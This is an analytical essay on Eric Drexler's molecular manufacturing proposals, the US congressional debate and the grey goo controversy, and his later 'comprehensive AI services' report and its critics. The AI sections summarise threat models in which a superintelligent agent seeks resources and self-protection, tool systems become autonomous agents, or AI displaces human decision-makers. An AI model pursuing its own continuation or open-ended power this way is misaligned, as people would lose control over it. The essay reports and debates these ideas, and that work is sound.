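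Mark Modzelewski, the Alliance's president, ridiculed the accusation, describing the accusers as "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits" and people living in their mothers' basements who had invented a "devious cabal". In early 2004 he wrote to Glenn Reynolds, a law professor and ally of Drexler's, comparing Reynolds's claims to a drunk's belief that insects were crawling under his skin. He added that the ideas of Drexler and his supporters were "comic relief". Smalley had thanked Drexler for inspiring him before disagreeing with him, but Modzelewski treated any association with Drexler as an embarrassment.

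### The case for leaving it out

The mainstream side had reasons besides embarrassment, including fear of a public backlash. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told the House that public doubts about safety had already hurt nuclear power, genetically modified foods and stem cell therapies, according to the Congressional Record (2003) for 7 May. He wanted research on the health effects of tiny particles, which he distinguished from worries that seemed "more in the realm of science fiction". The computer scientist Bill Joy and the novelist Michael Crichton had by then alarmed the public about self-copying machines. A federal study of Drexler's proposal could have looked like official confirmation that such machines were coming.

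In *Too Little, Too Late?*, an account of how the government came to fund research on nanotechnology's social effects, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) offer a harsher explanation, which they label as speculation. If self-copying machines could escape control, there would be a strong case for halting some research. They suggest that scientists found a halt unthinkable, so they had to regard the machines as impossible. This may explain some of the dispute's intensity, but it does not explain the objections, since Smalley had expressed doubts about assembler chemistry by 1997, three years before Joy's article.

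The other main reason was doubt that molecular manufacturing was feasible. Bennett and Sarewitz name Smalley and Mihail Roco, the National Science Foundation official who led the NNI, as known opponents of Drexler's ideas. Officials who agreed with them could have thought the study would give a bad idea government attention. But they might equally have welcomed it, as The New Atlantis pointed out, because a negative finding would have ended the argument. The risk for them was an inconclusive finding, which would have kept molecular manufacturing in the news.

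Cost is a less likely reason. Senator John Sununu complained that the bill's many overlapping reports would take money from research, and he considered the dangers of nanotechnology "remote and avoidable". But Congress changed the subject of the study instead of cutting it to save money.

The New Atlantis also claimed that politicians were funding nanotechnology because they believed in Drexler's version of it. Some evidence supports this: in November Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", and the original Senate bill defined nanotechnology as working "atom-by-atom, to create large structures". But the journal went too far in saying that lawmakers weren't thinking about stain-free trousers. Representative Jerry Costello cited stain-resistant trousers and sunscreen in his statement on the House bill, and many of his colleagues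 talked about computer chips, cancer detection and a trillion-dollar market.

### How superhuman AI came into the Act

The law that dropped the study of molecular manufacturing also listed the use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" as a societal concern. The idea came from the House, since neither earlier Senate text mentioned AI.

On 1 May, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to include the "possible development of non-human intelligence" in research on societal concerns. The committee adopted it by voice vote. Sherman also proposed the safety study, whose topics included the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The Act included both provisions in altered form.

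Sherman can be credited with the idea behind the Act's AI language, but the record does not show who chose its exact words. The House committee wrote in its report that researchers should consider technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today", which is closer to the final wording than Sherman's amendment was. Bennett and Sarewitz, who spoke to the congressional staff who drafted the legislation, write that the AI language reflected the concerns of one representative. They do not name the person, but Sherman fits the description.

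Sherman told the House that genetic engineering or computer engineering might produce new levels of intelligence that could protect people, compete with them or regard them as pets. He did not expect this within the decade, but thought preparing for it would take longer than that. For comparison, he cited the few years between Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear fission and the first nuclear weapons.

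Drexler's 1986 warning had paired self-copying assemblers with AI, and both appear in the Act. He may have influenced the AI clause, but this is unproven. Bennett and Sarewitz attribute the clause to the April hearing, where Peterson and Kurzweil both testified. Kurzweil, who had written books on intelligent machines, is at least as likely a source as Drexler.

These concerns received little funding. The committee rejected a proposal from Sherman and a colleague to reserve 5 per cent of the funding for research on social and ethical questions. Over the NNI's first four years, the National Science Foundation had spent about $10 million on such research, less than 0.4 per cent of federal spending on nanotechnology. In 2004 the foundation included AI among the subjects that a new centre on nanotechnology and society might study. Still, the clause shows that in 2003 a member of Congress could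 raise superhuman AI and win colleagues' agreement without a recorded vote, while negotiators dropped a study of Drexler's manufacturing proposal.

### What the 2006 review concluded

The National Research Council, which conducts studies for the National Academy of Sciences, answered Congress's question in a chapter of *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee found that self-assembly was certainly feasible for materials, because manufacturers already made membranes that way, and that it was also feasible for devices such as simple medical sensors. The answer was unsurprising, as The New Atlantis had predicted.

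But the committee chose to go beyond the question and considered whether manufacturing systems could build complex objects with molecular precision. This was close to what the House had originally wanted to know, though the change of wording meant Congress no longer required an answer.

They moved on to this question because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a serious error grows with the number of parts. If one joint in a thousand goes wrong, an object with 100 joints will come out perfect about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 10,000 joints only about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products need something more, such as a way to sort out the bad parts or limits on how the parts can move, which Drexler's machines would provide.

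The committee found some experimental support for controlling individual reactions. One group had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and another had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. But such experiments were slow and difficult, and the committee saw a huge gap between them and a factory. Drexler's proposal also required tools that nobody could yet make. His calculations used accepted science, but the committee considered the work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering. It quoted *Nanosystems*, where he had described his subject as "a class of as-yet unrealizable devices".

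It concluded that the speed, error rates and energy efficiency that such systems might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the best research path could not be predicted either. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to theoretical models and a long-term vision.

Drexler could reasonably read the committee's chapter as support for doing the research, since the committee found no physical law against his proposal and recommended experiments. It also compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel, written more than half a century before anyone reached space. But sceptics had reason to see the chapter as a polite refusal. The committee also compared the work with space elevators, which remained hypothetical, and said that Drexler's arguments did not amount to a research plan. Funding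 based on demonstrations would favour groups with laboratory results over Drexler, who had only theoretical designs.

The review came with no programme, budget or timetable, so the sceptics' reading is closer to what it meant in practice. On the science, though, it contradicted both men. The committee considered the possibility of assemblers an open question, although Smalley had ruled them out, and it thought nobody could yet know whether a nanofactory would have the computer-like reliability Drexler claimed. The review therefore gave neither Drexler's critics nor his supporters an official verdict to cite.

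### What "sidelined" means

Congress sidelined molecular manufacturing without forbidding research on it. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008, but it reserved none of that for Drexler's proposal and did not provide for a dedicated study of whether the proposal could work. A scientist who wanted to try mechanosynthesis could still apply for an ordinary grant, though the application would probably have gone to reviewers who shared some of Smalley's doubts.

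Meanwhile, the government was willing to fund chemistry and biology that Drexler's plan depended on. Before the Senate vote, Wyden and Senator Ted Stevens put on record that the Act covered biotechnology at the nanoscale. Wyden's first example, developing proteins that could manufacture biological structures, was close to the first step in Drexler's 1981 paper. Protein designers could seek federal money for that work without mentioning assemblers. The dry, rigid machinery that came next in Drexler's plan, which Smalley had spent two years attacking, had no comparable place in the programme.

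## Grey goo and what Drexler withdrew in 2004

The phrase "grey goo" appears in two paragraphs and a note of *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had expected the warning to cause some discomfort, but it came to dominate popular ideas about advanced nanotechnology. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that nobody needed to build machines that could cause a grey goo disaster. Much of the press reported that he had changed his mind.

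### The scenario and its arithmetic

Popular accounts of grey goo often merge two passages from different chapters of the book. In the earlier one, which is about productivity, Drexler estimated that a machine able to copy itself would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he rounded this up to a billion to be safe. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that such a machine, placing a million atoms a second, would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium.

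He then imagined one of these machines floating in a bottle of chemicals. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy also makes copies, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is about 68.7 billion, which matches the book's "over 68 billion". Drexler carried the doubling further, and most of his later figures also hold up if each machine consists of a billion carbon atoms:

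| Total reached | Doublings needed | Time needed | Drexler's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 billion machines | 36 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| One ton | 66 | 18 hours | Less than a day |
| Mass of the Earth | 138 | 38 hours | Less than two days |
| Mass of the Sun and planets | 157 | 43 hours | Four hours after the Earth |

The last step, from the mass of the Earth to that of the Sun, should take about five hours, since the Sun is about 333,000 times as heavy. The error doesn't affect Drexler's point, because he ended the passage by saying the bottle would have run dry long before. He was showing how quickly doubling exhausts any supply of materials.

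The warning comes seven chapters later and concerns machines that can feed themselves outdoors. "Plants" with "leaves" no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Drexler wrote that such machines need not be grey or gooey. He chose the name "grey goo" to make the point that something able to wipe out life might still be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass".

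The figures for the bottle do not apply to this scenario. Machines in the open would have to find energy and usable atoms, and once they had eaten their surroundings, only those at the edge of the mass could keep growing. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) was the first attempt at a quantitative study ("ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem). The New Statesman described trees, houses and people melting before a tide of goo that could in theory outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This wrongly applies the growth rate from the bottle to the machines in the wild, which come from a different chapter.

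### How the warning became a charge against Drexler

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. According to World Wide Words' *Grey goo*, he argued that self-copying machines might escape control and turn the planet and everything living on it into a useless mass. *Grey goo* describes Joy as "hardly a techno-Luddite", and his position made the warning harder to dismiss than one from an opponent of technology.

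Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. University of Toronto Magazine describes its swarms of tiny flying robots as evolving and infecting people. The danger in *Engines of Creation* is mindless growth, but people soon treated the two dangers as one subject. By March 2003, Phillips was asking in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* (2003) whether scare stories would stifle nanotechnology at birth.

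Smalley blamed Drexler for the fear of grey goo. He had dismissed the danger as a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream", a phrase Drexler quoted in his April 2003 open letter to him. Smalley ended their exchange by accusing Drexler and his circle of scaring children. He argued that Drexler had invented an impossible danger and was turning the public against real science.

In the preface to *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) wrote that researchers working on particles and coatings could not deliver what the public expected of nanotechnology, and had no intention of releasing swarms of any kind. In his account, they saw his technical work and the monsters of popular culture as "a single blob of inflammatory ideas", and found it convenient to call all of it nonsense. He blamed this reaction for making molecular manufacturing "a taboo subject for a decade"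 in the United States. He had an obvious interest in this explanation, and it leaves out the chemists' objections, but it does fit the worry about public backlash that members of Congress expressed in 2003.

The ETC Group, a Canadian-based campaign organisation, blamed the industry for keeping the fear alive. Its *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) described an internet search that combined Drexler's and Crichton's names with "goo", "Prey" and "fear". Only two of the 60 results treated grey goo as a serious threat. Most of the discussion came from sources such as *Nature*, *The Economist*, an industry trade journal and testimony to legislators, where people worried that the public was afraid. The group also pointed out that *Prey* had lasted only eight weeks on the *New York Times* paperback list.

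This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The word "fear" would tend to pick out commentary about fear, and the paperback list leaves out hardback sales. ETC Group also wanted a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles, so it had a reason to present grey goo as a distraction from those particles. Still, if its researchers were right, Drexler was being blamed for a panic that his critics were helping to publicise.

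### Fast growth without free-moving machines

Phoenix and Drexler's paper, "Safe exponential manufacturing", appeared in *Nanotechnology* on 9 June 2004. They had to find a way to make manufacturing safe when a useful system has to multiply its own capacity. In 1986 Drexler had described assemblers that each had everything they needed to make another.

Exponential growth requires only that some of the output goes into making more production equipment. A factory can do this with arms that stay in place and depend on it for power, instructions and parts. According to the Institute of Physics announcement reprinted in Nanobot's *Gray Goo Who?* (2004), an arm pulled from such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". The factory itself would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need purified raw materials.

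According to the abstract, as quoted by Boing Boing (2004), such systems do not need to move about, use natural resources or undergo incremental mutation. Grey goo depends on the first two abilities, because it would have to spread and feed on natural material rather than purified chemicals. Without mutation, the machines could not gradually acquire either ability.

Growth could still be very fast. Drexler wrote in 2006 that a ten-kilogram factory might make ten kilograms of products in hours or less. If each factory took ten hours to make another, one factory would become 1,024 in about four days. But someone would have to supply the power and feedstock for each round, and could stop doing so.

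The argument depends on what "self-replicating" means. Drexler had told Smalley that a nanofactory's products would include more nanofactories, so in one sense the system does copy itself. But he and Phoenix removed its ability to do so unaided. Drexler later made a similar argument about AI agents.

In the paper, Phoenix and Drexler argued only that nobody making products would have a reason to take on the difficult work of designing runaway machines, not that such machines were impossible. That is a good reason not to expect an accident, but a weaker reason not to expect someone to cause a disaster deliberately. According to ETC Group, a study for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, released about a week earlier with Freitas as a consultant, had concluded that self-copying machines were possible. The paper also did not answer Smalley's chemical objection, because a factory's arms would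 have to carry out the same reactions as an assembler's. ETC Group noted that Drexler's scientific critics had not yet responded, and doubted that they would find nanofactories any more plausible.

### Whether it was a disavowal

Nine days after the paper appeared, Drexler (2004) called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for *Times Higher Education*. If he could go back, he wrote, he would choose a "less appealingly alliterative term", and he suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He would also have described desktop factories sooner, so that people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

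Drexler did not regret the warning. He wrote that it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks, and in 1986 he had feared that the public would be too taken with the benefits to notice the risks. He still held that physical law does not forbid runaway replication.

His main worry was now what people would choose to do with molecular manufacturing in a world of economic and military competition. In the paper, he and Phoenix warned that a convenient manufacturing capacity could produce powerful weapons in unprecedented quantity and lead to an arms race, war or oppression. Such weapons would not need to copy themselves, and might be harder to find than weapons that did. He had written in his letter of April 2003 that he had argued "from the beginning" that the potential for abuse made research by the United States and its allies imperative.

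Drexler had publicly rejected the free-moving assembler before June 2004, so he could hardly have withdrawn it then. *Nanosystems* had put the machinery in a factory in 1992. In the exchange that Baum introduced in December 2003, Drexler told Smalley that nanofactories contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

It is therefore a mistake to call the 2004 paper a disavowal, though Drexler had helped make that mistake possible. *Engines of Creation* was still selling well and still described the old assemblers.

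Some of Drexler's later statements come closer to a withdrawal than what he said in 2004, when he acknowledged that he had "sketched a worst-case scenario". Two years later he traced the trouble to "a misreading of *Engines*". *No gooey nonsense* (Drexler, 2008), his comment on a journal article that credited him with first hinting at grey goo, went further and called the scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of "a few quite different statements" in his book. This is a fair account of the evolving swarms of fiction, which he never proposed, but not of the book, in which he described artificial bacteria destroying the biosphere and gave the scenario its name.

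### How the press and critics took it

The publicity encouraged people to see the paper as a retreat. The Institute of Physics announced that the paper "admits" that self-replicating machines are not vital, and called this "contrary to previous understanding", although Drexler had held the view for about twelve years. The Foresight Institute's release, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), was milder.

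Newspapers mostly reported that the danger had passed. ETC Group collected the headlines, among them the *Guardian*'s "Civilisation safe as nanobot threat fades", the BBC's "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'" and the *Scotsman*'s "'Grey goo' destruction theorist changes tack". Jim Giles's report in *Nature* had a more cautious headline, "Nanotech takes small step towards burying 'grey goo'", and quoted Drexler as wishing he had never used the term. Someone who knew Drexler only from this coverage would have concluded that he had raised an alarm about the end of the world and then called it off, though nobody quoted in these reports drew that conclusion. That reputation was awkward for a writer who would return to dangerous technology.

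ETC Group thought that the paper "reverses his earlier position", but Drexler had changed his position more than a decade before. The group also complained that journalists had "completely missed" the argument about weapons, although the *Sydney Morning Herald* did report the danger of non-replicating weapons. Drexler quoted that story as an example of incoherent coverage, because two sentences before mentioning the danger it reported him as saying that there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology".

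The best short account is *Notes & Briefs*, published that summer in The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler. It said he had "thoroughly backed away" from grey goo, but added that he had been calling it extremely unlikely for a decade and was now saying so more forcefully. The Foresight Institute later described the change in similar terms. Its *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* lists the 2004 paper among several studies that "emphasized the advantages" of desktop factories.

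If the engineering was old and the emphasis was new, the paper was partly public relations. The timing supports this reading. Congress had dropped the feasibility study six months earlier, and Drexler launched a new website at about the same time as the paper. The Foresight Institute's new president told The New Atlantis that he wanted the institute to be "more relevant" to leaders in government and business. This does not make the paper wrong, and its correction was overdue.

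Drexler's withdrawal did not end the fear of grey goo. Three days before it was published, the *New York Times* had printed an interview in which Bill Joy was still worried about grey goo, according to Planet Zero's *Bill Joy on Civilization-changing Events* (2004). Official opinion was calmer, but for reasons that owed little to Drexler's argument. In July, Britain's Royal Society reported that self-copying machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. Drexler had instead argued that molecular manufacturing, which he assumed would work, did not need them.

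## Drexler's AI work and the view that it was judged on its arguments

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for FHI, Drexler argued that AI research could speed itself up enormously without any single AI system rewriting itself. About fifteen years earlier, he had made a similar argument that manufacturing could grow fast without self-copying machines.

Drexler was disputing an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1960s Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pictured such a machine as an agent with goals of its own. It would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, since both help with almost any goal. Drexler found an intelligence explosion plausible but denied that an agent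 had to drive it.

Drexler worked out the argument in online documents that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He also presented it at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Many of the people best placed to judge the report had therefore encountered its argument before publication.

### AI development as a set of tasks

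Drexler starts with how people make AI systems. Some design training methods, others build performance tests, and others search for better network designs or work on chips. People then consult users, build prototypes, and test and monitor the systems. These jobs depend on one another only loosely, and nobody has to be good at every one.

If advances in AI gradually automate every task people do, they will gradually automate AI research too, since it consists of such tasks. By 2017 researchers were already using AI to search for better network designs, although people still had to define what the search covered. In his 2018 talk, Drexler recalled that a senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings that govern training would require human judgment. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind then published a method that chose the settings better than people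 did.

Each automated task can speed up others, because a better training method produces better tools for designing the next one. This feedback runs through many tools, laboratories and people, with one system helping to build another, and none has to modify itself. Drexler thought that packing the whole process into one self-transforming agent would be harder and would gain nothing, since putting a complicated process inside a single agent does not simplify it. He wrote that such general-purpose agents were possible products of AI development, not components of it.

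He also redefined general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities. On this definition, a collection of AI services is general if it can create new services. He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In the talk he said that the C in CAIS serves the same purpose as the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

His main example was translation. A system that knew more history, chemistry and psychology than any person would translate better, but it would still only turn one text into another, and nothing about the job would reward it for seizing power. Drexler thought people found this hard to imagine because they use "intelligent" for both a child who learns quickly and an expert who solves hard problems. Learning and skill usually go together in people, but AI developers can separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that learns nothing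 more.

Drexler expected the world to include AI agents. He was content to call a self-driving car an agent, since it plans and acts, as long as its job had limits on time and resources. He expected armies and companies to hand quick tactical decisions to machines but keep strategic ones, because strategy moves slowly enough for people to compare options and people in charge do not like giving up power.

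He also accepted that AI services would make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He hoped that by then others would have AI security services strong enough to contain it. In the preface he wrote that what AI systems might choose to do was a relatively tractable problem, and that it was harder to deal with what people might choose to do with them.

The argument is strong on what is possible, since if AI can automate research at all, it can do so piece by piece, without a machine that rewrites itself. It is weaker on what people will want, because it relies on Drexler's judgment that unbounded agents offer nothing services cannot. The model is also hard to test because it is partly a recommendation, as he acknowledged, and a company that builds powerful general agents may be proving him wrong or merely ignoring his advice.

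### The parallel with self-copying machines

One of the report's first critics noticed the resemblance to Drexler's earlier work. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, offered Drexler's background in nanotechnology as "useful context" for the model. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had talked it over with Drexler several times. He saw "clear parallels" between Drexler's preference for atomically precise manufacturing over self-replicating machines and his preference for AI services over a self-improving superintelligence. Ngo did not develop the comparison, but it holds up in some detail:

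| | Manufacturing (2004) | AI (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Design that people feared | A free-moving assembler that copies itself | A single agent that rewrites itself |
| What fast growth needs | Factories that make more factories | AI tools that help make better AI tools |
| Why nobody needs the feared design | A fixed factory can make the same products | Task-focused services can do the same work |
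| Main remaining danger | People making weapons in quantity | People misusing services, or using them to build a dangerous agent |

The argument works better for factories than for AI. An arm taken out of a nanofactory is useless, but a developer can take the language model out of a translation service and turn it into an agent with some extra software and new instructions. Many companies also want an AI system that can take a broad goal and pursue it on its own, whereas nobody buying a laptop wants an assembler that can gather its own materials outdoors.

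Drexler has conceded part of this. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he wrote that, judging by language models, general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He expected people to build them, though he still saw no good argument for doing so.

### The essays in *AI Prospects*

Drexler has continued the argument in *AI Prospects*, an online newsletter. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade, wrote a guide called *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He is an admirer and says that some of his own articles grew out of Drexler's ideas.

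Drexler says some of the essays are about where the technology is heading. He still distinguishes the recursive improvement of AI, which he considers nearly inevitable, from the self-improvement of a single system. He expects AI to make software more plentiful and more secure. He also thinks AI systems may come to hold knowledge in forms less opaque than today's neural networks.

Other essays criticise imagining future AI as a creature. Every intelligence people have known came from evolution, which eliminated whatever failed to preserve itself, so people expect any intelligence to want to survive. Drexler thinks this misleads them about machines that engineers design for a purpose. Cotton-Barratt writes that Drexler can seem "almost triggered" when people talk about "the AI", as if there would be only one. Drexler also looks for safety in how people build a system, so that they do not have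 to trust every component.

Drexler's essays on strategy start from the claim that many possible futures would leave everyone better off than they are now, which makes an arms race a poor choice for all sides. He would rather change the conditions in which governments act than persuade them to be generous. He expects cooperation to look more attractive as the technology advances and people understand their position better. His letters to Smalley stressed the danger of falling behind rivals, but he now gives more weight to finding a way out of the competition.

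Cotton-Barratt lists several important questions that Drexler says little about, including when people would want agents even if other systems were available, whether the cost of very large models will concentrate economic power, and how a world full of such capabilities might go badly wrong. The question about agents is the most serious gap, because Ngo had pressed Drexler on it in 2019.

### How Alexander and Ngo judged the report

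Long responses to the report were mostly about AI, which is the main evidence for the view that the nanotechnology disputes mattered little.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* in August 2019. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2019) introduced Drexler as a researcher who worked alongside Bostrom, and never mentioned nanotechnology. Alexander asked whether some jobs need a general reasoner, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, where there are few past examples to learn from. He also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, and whether a system can think well without making agent-like choices, such as what to read next. He expected pressure to build a true agent eventually, since it would be more effective, and could not see why Drexler disagreed.

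Alexander also got an important point wrong when he told his readers that automating every part of AI research would be a "weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose first. Drexler had argued nearly the opposite, that automating research was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. A reader can judge a work by its content and still miss some of it, especially in a 200-page report whose claims, Alexander complained, all "start sounding the same after a while".

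Alexander's review reached no firm conclusion, and his opinion later moved in both directions. *Eric Drexler*, a page in an index of his later blog, reproduces a passage in which he says that Drexler's argument convinced him when he first read it, but that a counterargument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, then "unconvinced" him. His view was favorable again by February 2024, when Alexander (2024), in *Links For February 2024*, counted the report among the works of AI futurism that had "aged the best" in the era of language models and gave Drexler "lots of credit" for a successful prediction. Drexler's history in nanotechnology was the same throughout, and Alexander changed his mind because of other people's arguments and the arrival of new AI systems.

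Ngo's criticism was more detailed. He thought Drexler faced a dilemma because powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He argued that many tasks do not divide neatly, citing his own post as an example. To write it, he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He added that if many services needed the same mental faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them.

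Ngo also expected competition to push people out. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI system's advice, a company would have no reason to keep the executive and might give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

The two also disagreed about where safety researchers should put their effort. Ngo gave the example of a 50 per cent risk and a 5 per cent risk. Cutting the larger by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting the smaller by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. He thought agents were much more likely than services to cause a catastrophe, so he wanted most of the research to focus on agents unless work on services was far easier. He found CAIS most valuable as a research agenda, and thought it a poor guide to the period that worried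 him most.

Ngo's post is better evidence than Alexander's review of whether the history mattered. Alexander's silence about nanotechnology could mean that he thought it irrelevant, or that he was being polite. Ngo used the earlier work to explain how Drexler thinks, and then argued with him about AI. But he mentioned only the proposal, not the quarrel with Smalley or the decision in Congress.

Alexander showed his review to several people who still thought superintelligent agents were more likely than services. Many referred him to essays by Gwern Branwen and Yudkowsky on why AI systems built as tools tend to turn into agents. Both essays were older than Drexler's report, and Yudkowsky had written his in reply to someone else. Anyone who rejected Drexler's conclusion for the reasons in these essays would have rejected it from another author too.

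### The model against the AI of 2025 and 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that test the model on its subject, the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a study of how much coding agents speed up the company's work, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

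Drexler had expected AI to take over research gradually, one task at a time, and that is happening. The uneven success rates across tasks support his view only weakly, because a single general agent would also be better at some jobs than others. The way the models improve supports it better, because people and agents work on the next model and the company trains it as a separate product, without any system having to rewrite itself.

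Drexler was less successful in predicting what kind of AI would do these jobs. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised jobs. Alexander, explaining the idea in 2019, saw no reason to write a single AI that both translated languages and played Go. A few years later, one language model could translate, write software and answer medical questions. Developers do adapt such models to particular roles, and Drexler has pointed to this as a form of specialisation, but the models had general abilities before developers adapted them.

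Agents also have a bigger part in research than Drexler allowed for. He said that general-purpose, self-transforming agents would not be components of AI development. OpenAI's general-purpose agents are now components of it, although they do not transform themselves. But they mostly work as he recommended. A researcher hands over a task of limited size and gets back a result. AI companies also run large teams of agents that each do part of a bigger job, much like the division of labour in the report.

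Whether people will stay in charge is still open. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. This fits Drexler's picture, but perhaps not for the reason he gave. He expected people to keep the important decisions because they would want to and because their guidance was useful. Some are involved now because the agents still get stuck, and the share of work that agents finished alone at least doubled between March and October.

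The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. eWeek noted that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times more agent running time produced 3.1 times more scientific output. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

Drexler wrote that AI development could reach a pace that was "readily controlled" and had no obvious limits. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and wanted mandatory safety rules. Drexler may be right in a technical sense, since a company can slow its own research whenever it likes. But Pachocki was appealing to the whole industry, where control also depends on what rivals do.

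Alexander's 2024 praise therefore fits Drexler's account of research better than his account of agents. Because his record is mixed, readers have much to dispute in his AI work without returning to the debate over assemblers.

### People who never opened the report

Alexander, Ngo and Cotton-Barratt all took the trouble to read Drexler. Their responses cannot reveal who decided not to, or why.

Readers had reasons unrelated to nanotechnology to skip Drexler's report. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised it because it was a "gargantuan 210 page document". His summary, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, concentrated on the early chapters, and some people will know the model only from it. Drexler assumed that readers were familiar with deep learning and with AI safety debates from around 2016 to 2018. He apologised for making little effort to credit earlier work,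 which academics tend to mind. Cotton-Barratt calls his writing abstract and dense. He warns newcomers that their eyes may glaze over, or that they may mistake an argument for a simpler one and dismiss it.

There would be no record of a reader who gave up for any of these reasons, or of one who saw Drexler's name, remembered his argument with Smalley and decided not to read the work. Alexander recalled Drexler saying, a few years before the review, that the AI work was getting "a mixed reception", but Alexander did not record why.

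The known readers also came from a narrow group. Drexler had written the report largely in reply to the AI safety community, and members of that community reviewed it. Many of them already took seriously the idea that an unbuilt technology could transform the world. Their willingness to argue with him about agents does not show how a chemist who had followed the 2003 letters would have reacted to seeing Drexler's name on the report.

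## The view that the nanotechnology history made the AI work seem marginal

A reader who had followed the nanotechnology disputes had reason to trust *Reframing Superintelligence* less than a report by a stranger. The report is more than 200 pages long and relies heavily on Drexler's judgment about what people will build. Few readers can check each claim, so many will start with his record. A Nobel laureate in chemistry had called his best-known claim impossible, Congress had dropped a study of it, and nobody had built an assembler more than thirty years after *Engines of Creation*.

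Drexler's argument about AI also resembles his argument about nanotechnology. Someone who thought the nanotechnology argument left out the hard part, how to build what it described, might expect the same gap in the AI argument.

Discounting a forecaster for a poor record is ordinary caution, but avoiding the AI work because any link with Drexler was embarrassing would be stigma. The head of the NanoBusiness Alliance showed that attitude when, according to The New Atlantis, he told one of Drexler's allies that his writing rested on "delusional fantasies". Either reaction could have reduced the readership of the 2019 report, but only stigma would be unfair to Drexler. Much of the material for this view comes from Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, and the physicist Richard Jones, but neither applies it to the report.

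### Becker and the Singularity

Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks the belief, common among powerful people in the technology industry, that technology will solve every human problem and even defeat death. One chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is mainly about Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that people will merge with intelligent machines by 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. His plan depends on Drexler's nanotechnology, because it requires tiny robots that would read the contents of living brains and later spread through space in swarms, turning planets and stars into computers.

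Becker discusses Drexler at length. He reports that Drexler expected assemblers to provide permanent abundance, cure ageing and make advanced AI possible. Becker adds that Drexler signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and once said, "I agree with most of the Extropian ideas". The Extropians were a group of futurists in the 1990s who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Becker retells Drexler's exchange with Smalley and concludes that Smalley was right on one central point, since Drexler had not explained how anyone could build an assembler. He calls the prospects of this kind of nanotechnology "rather poor".

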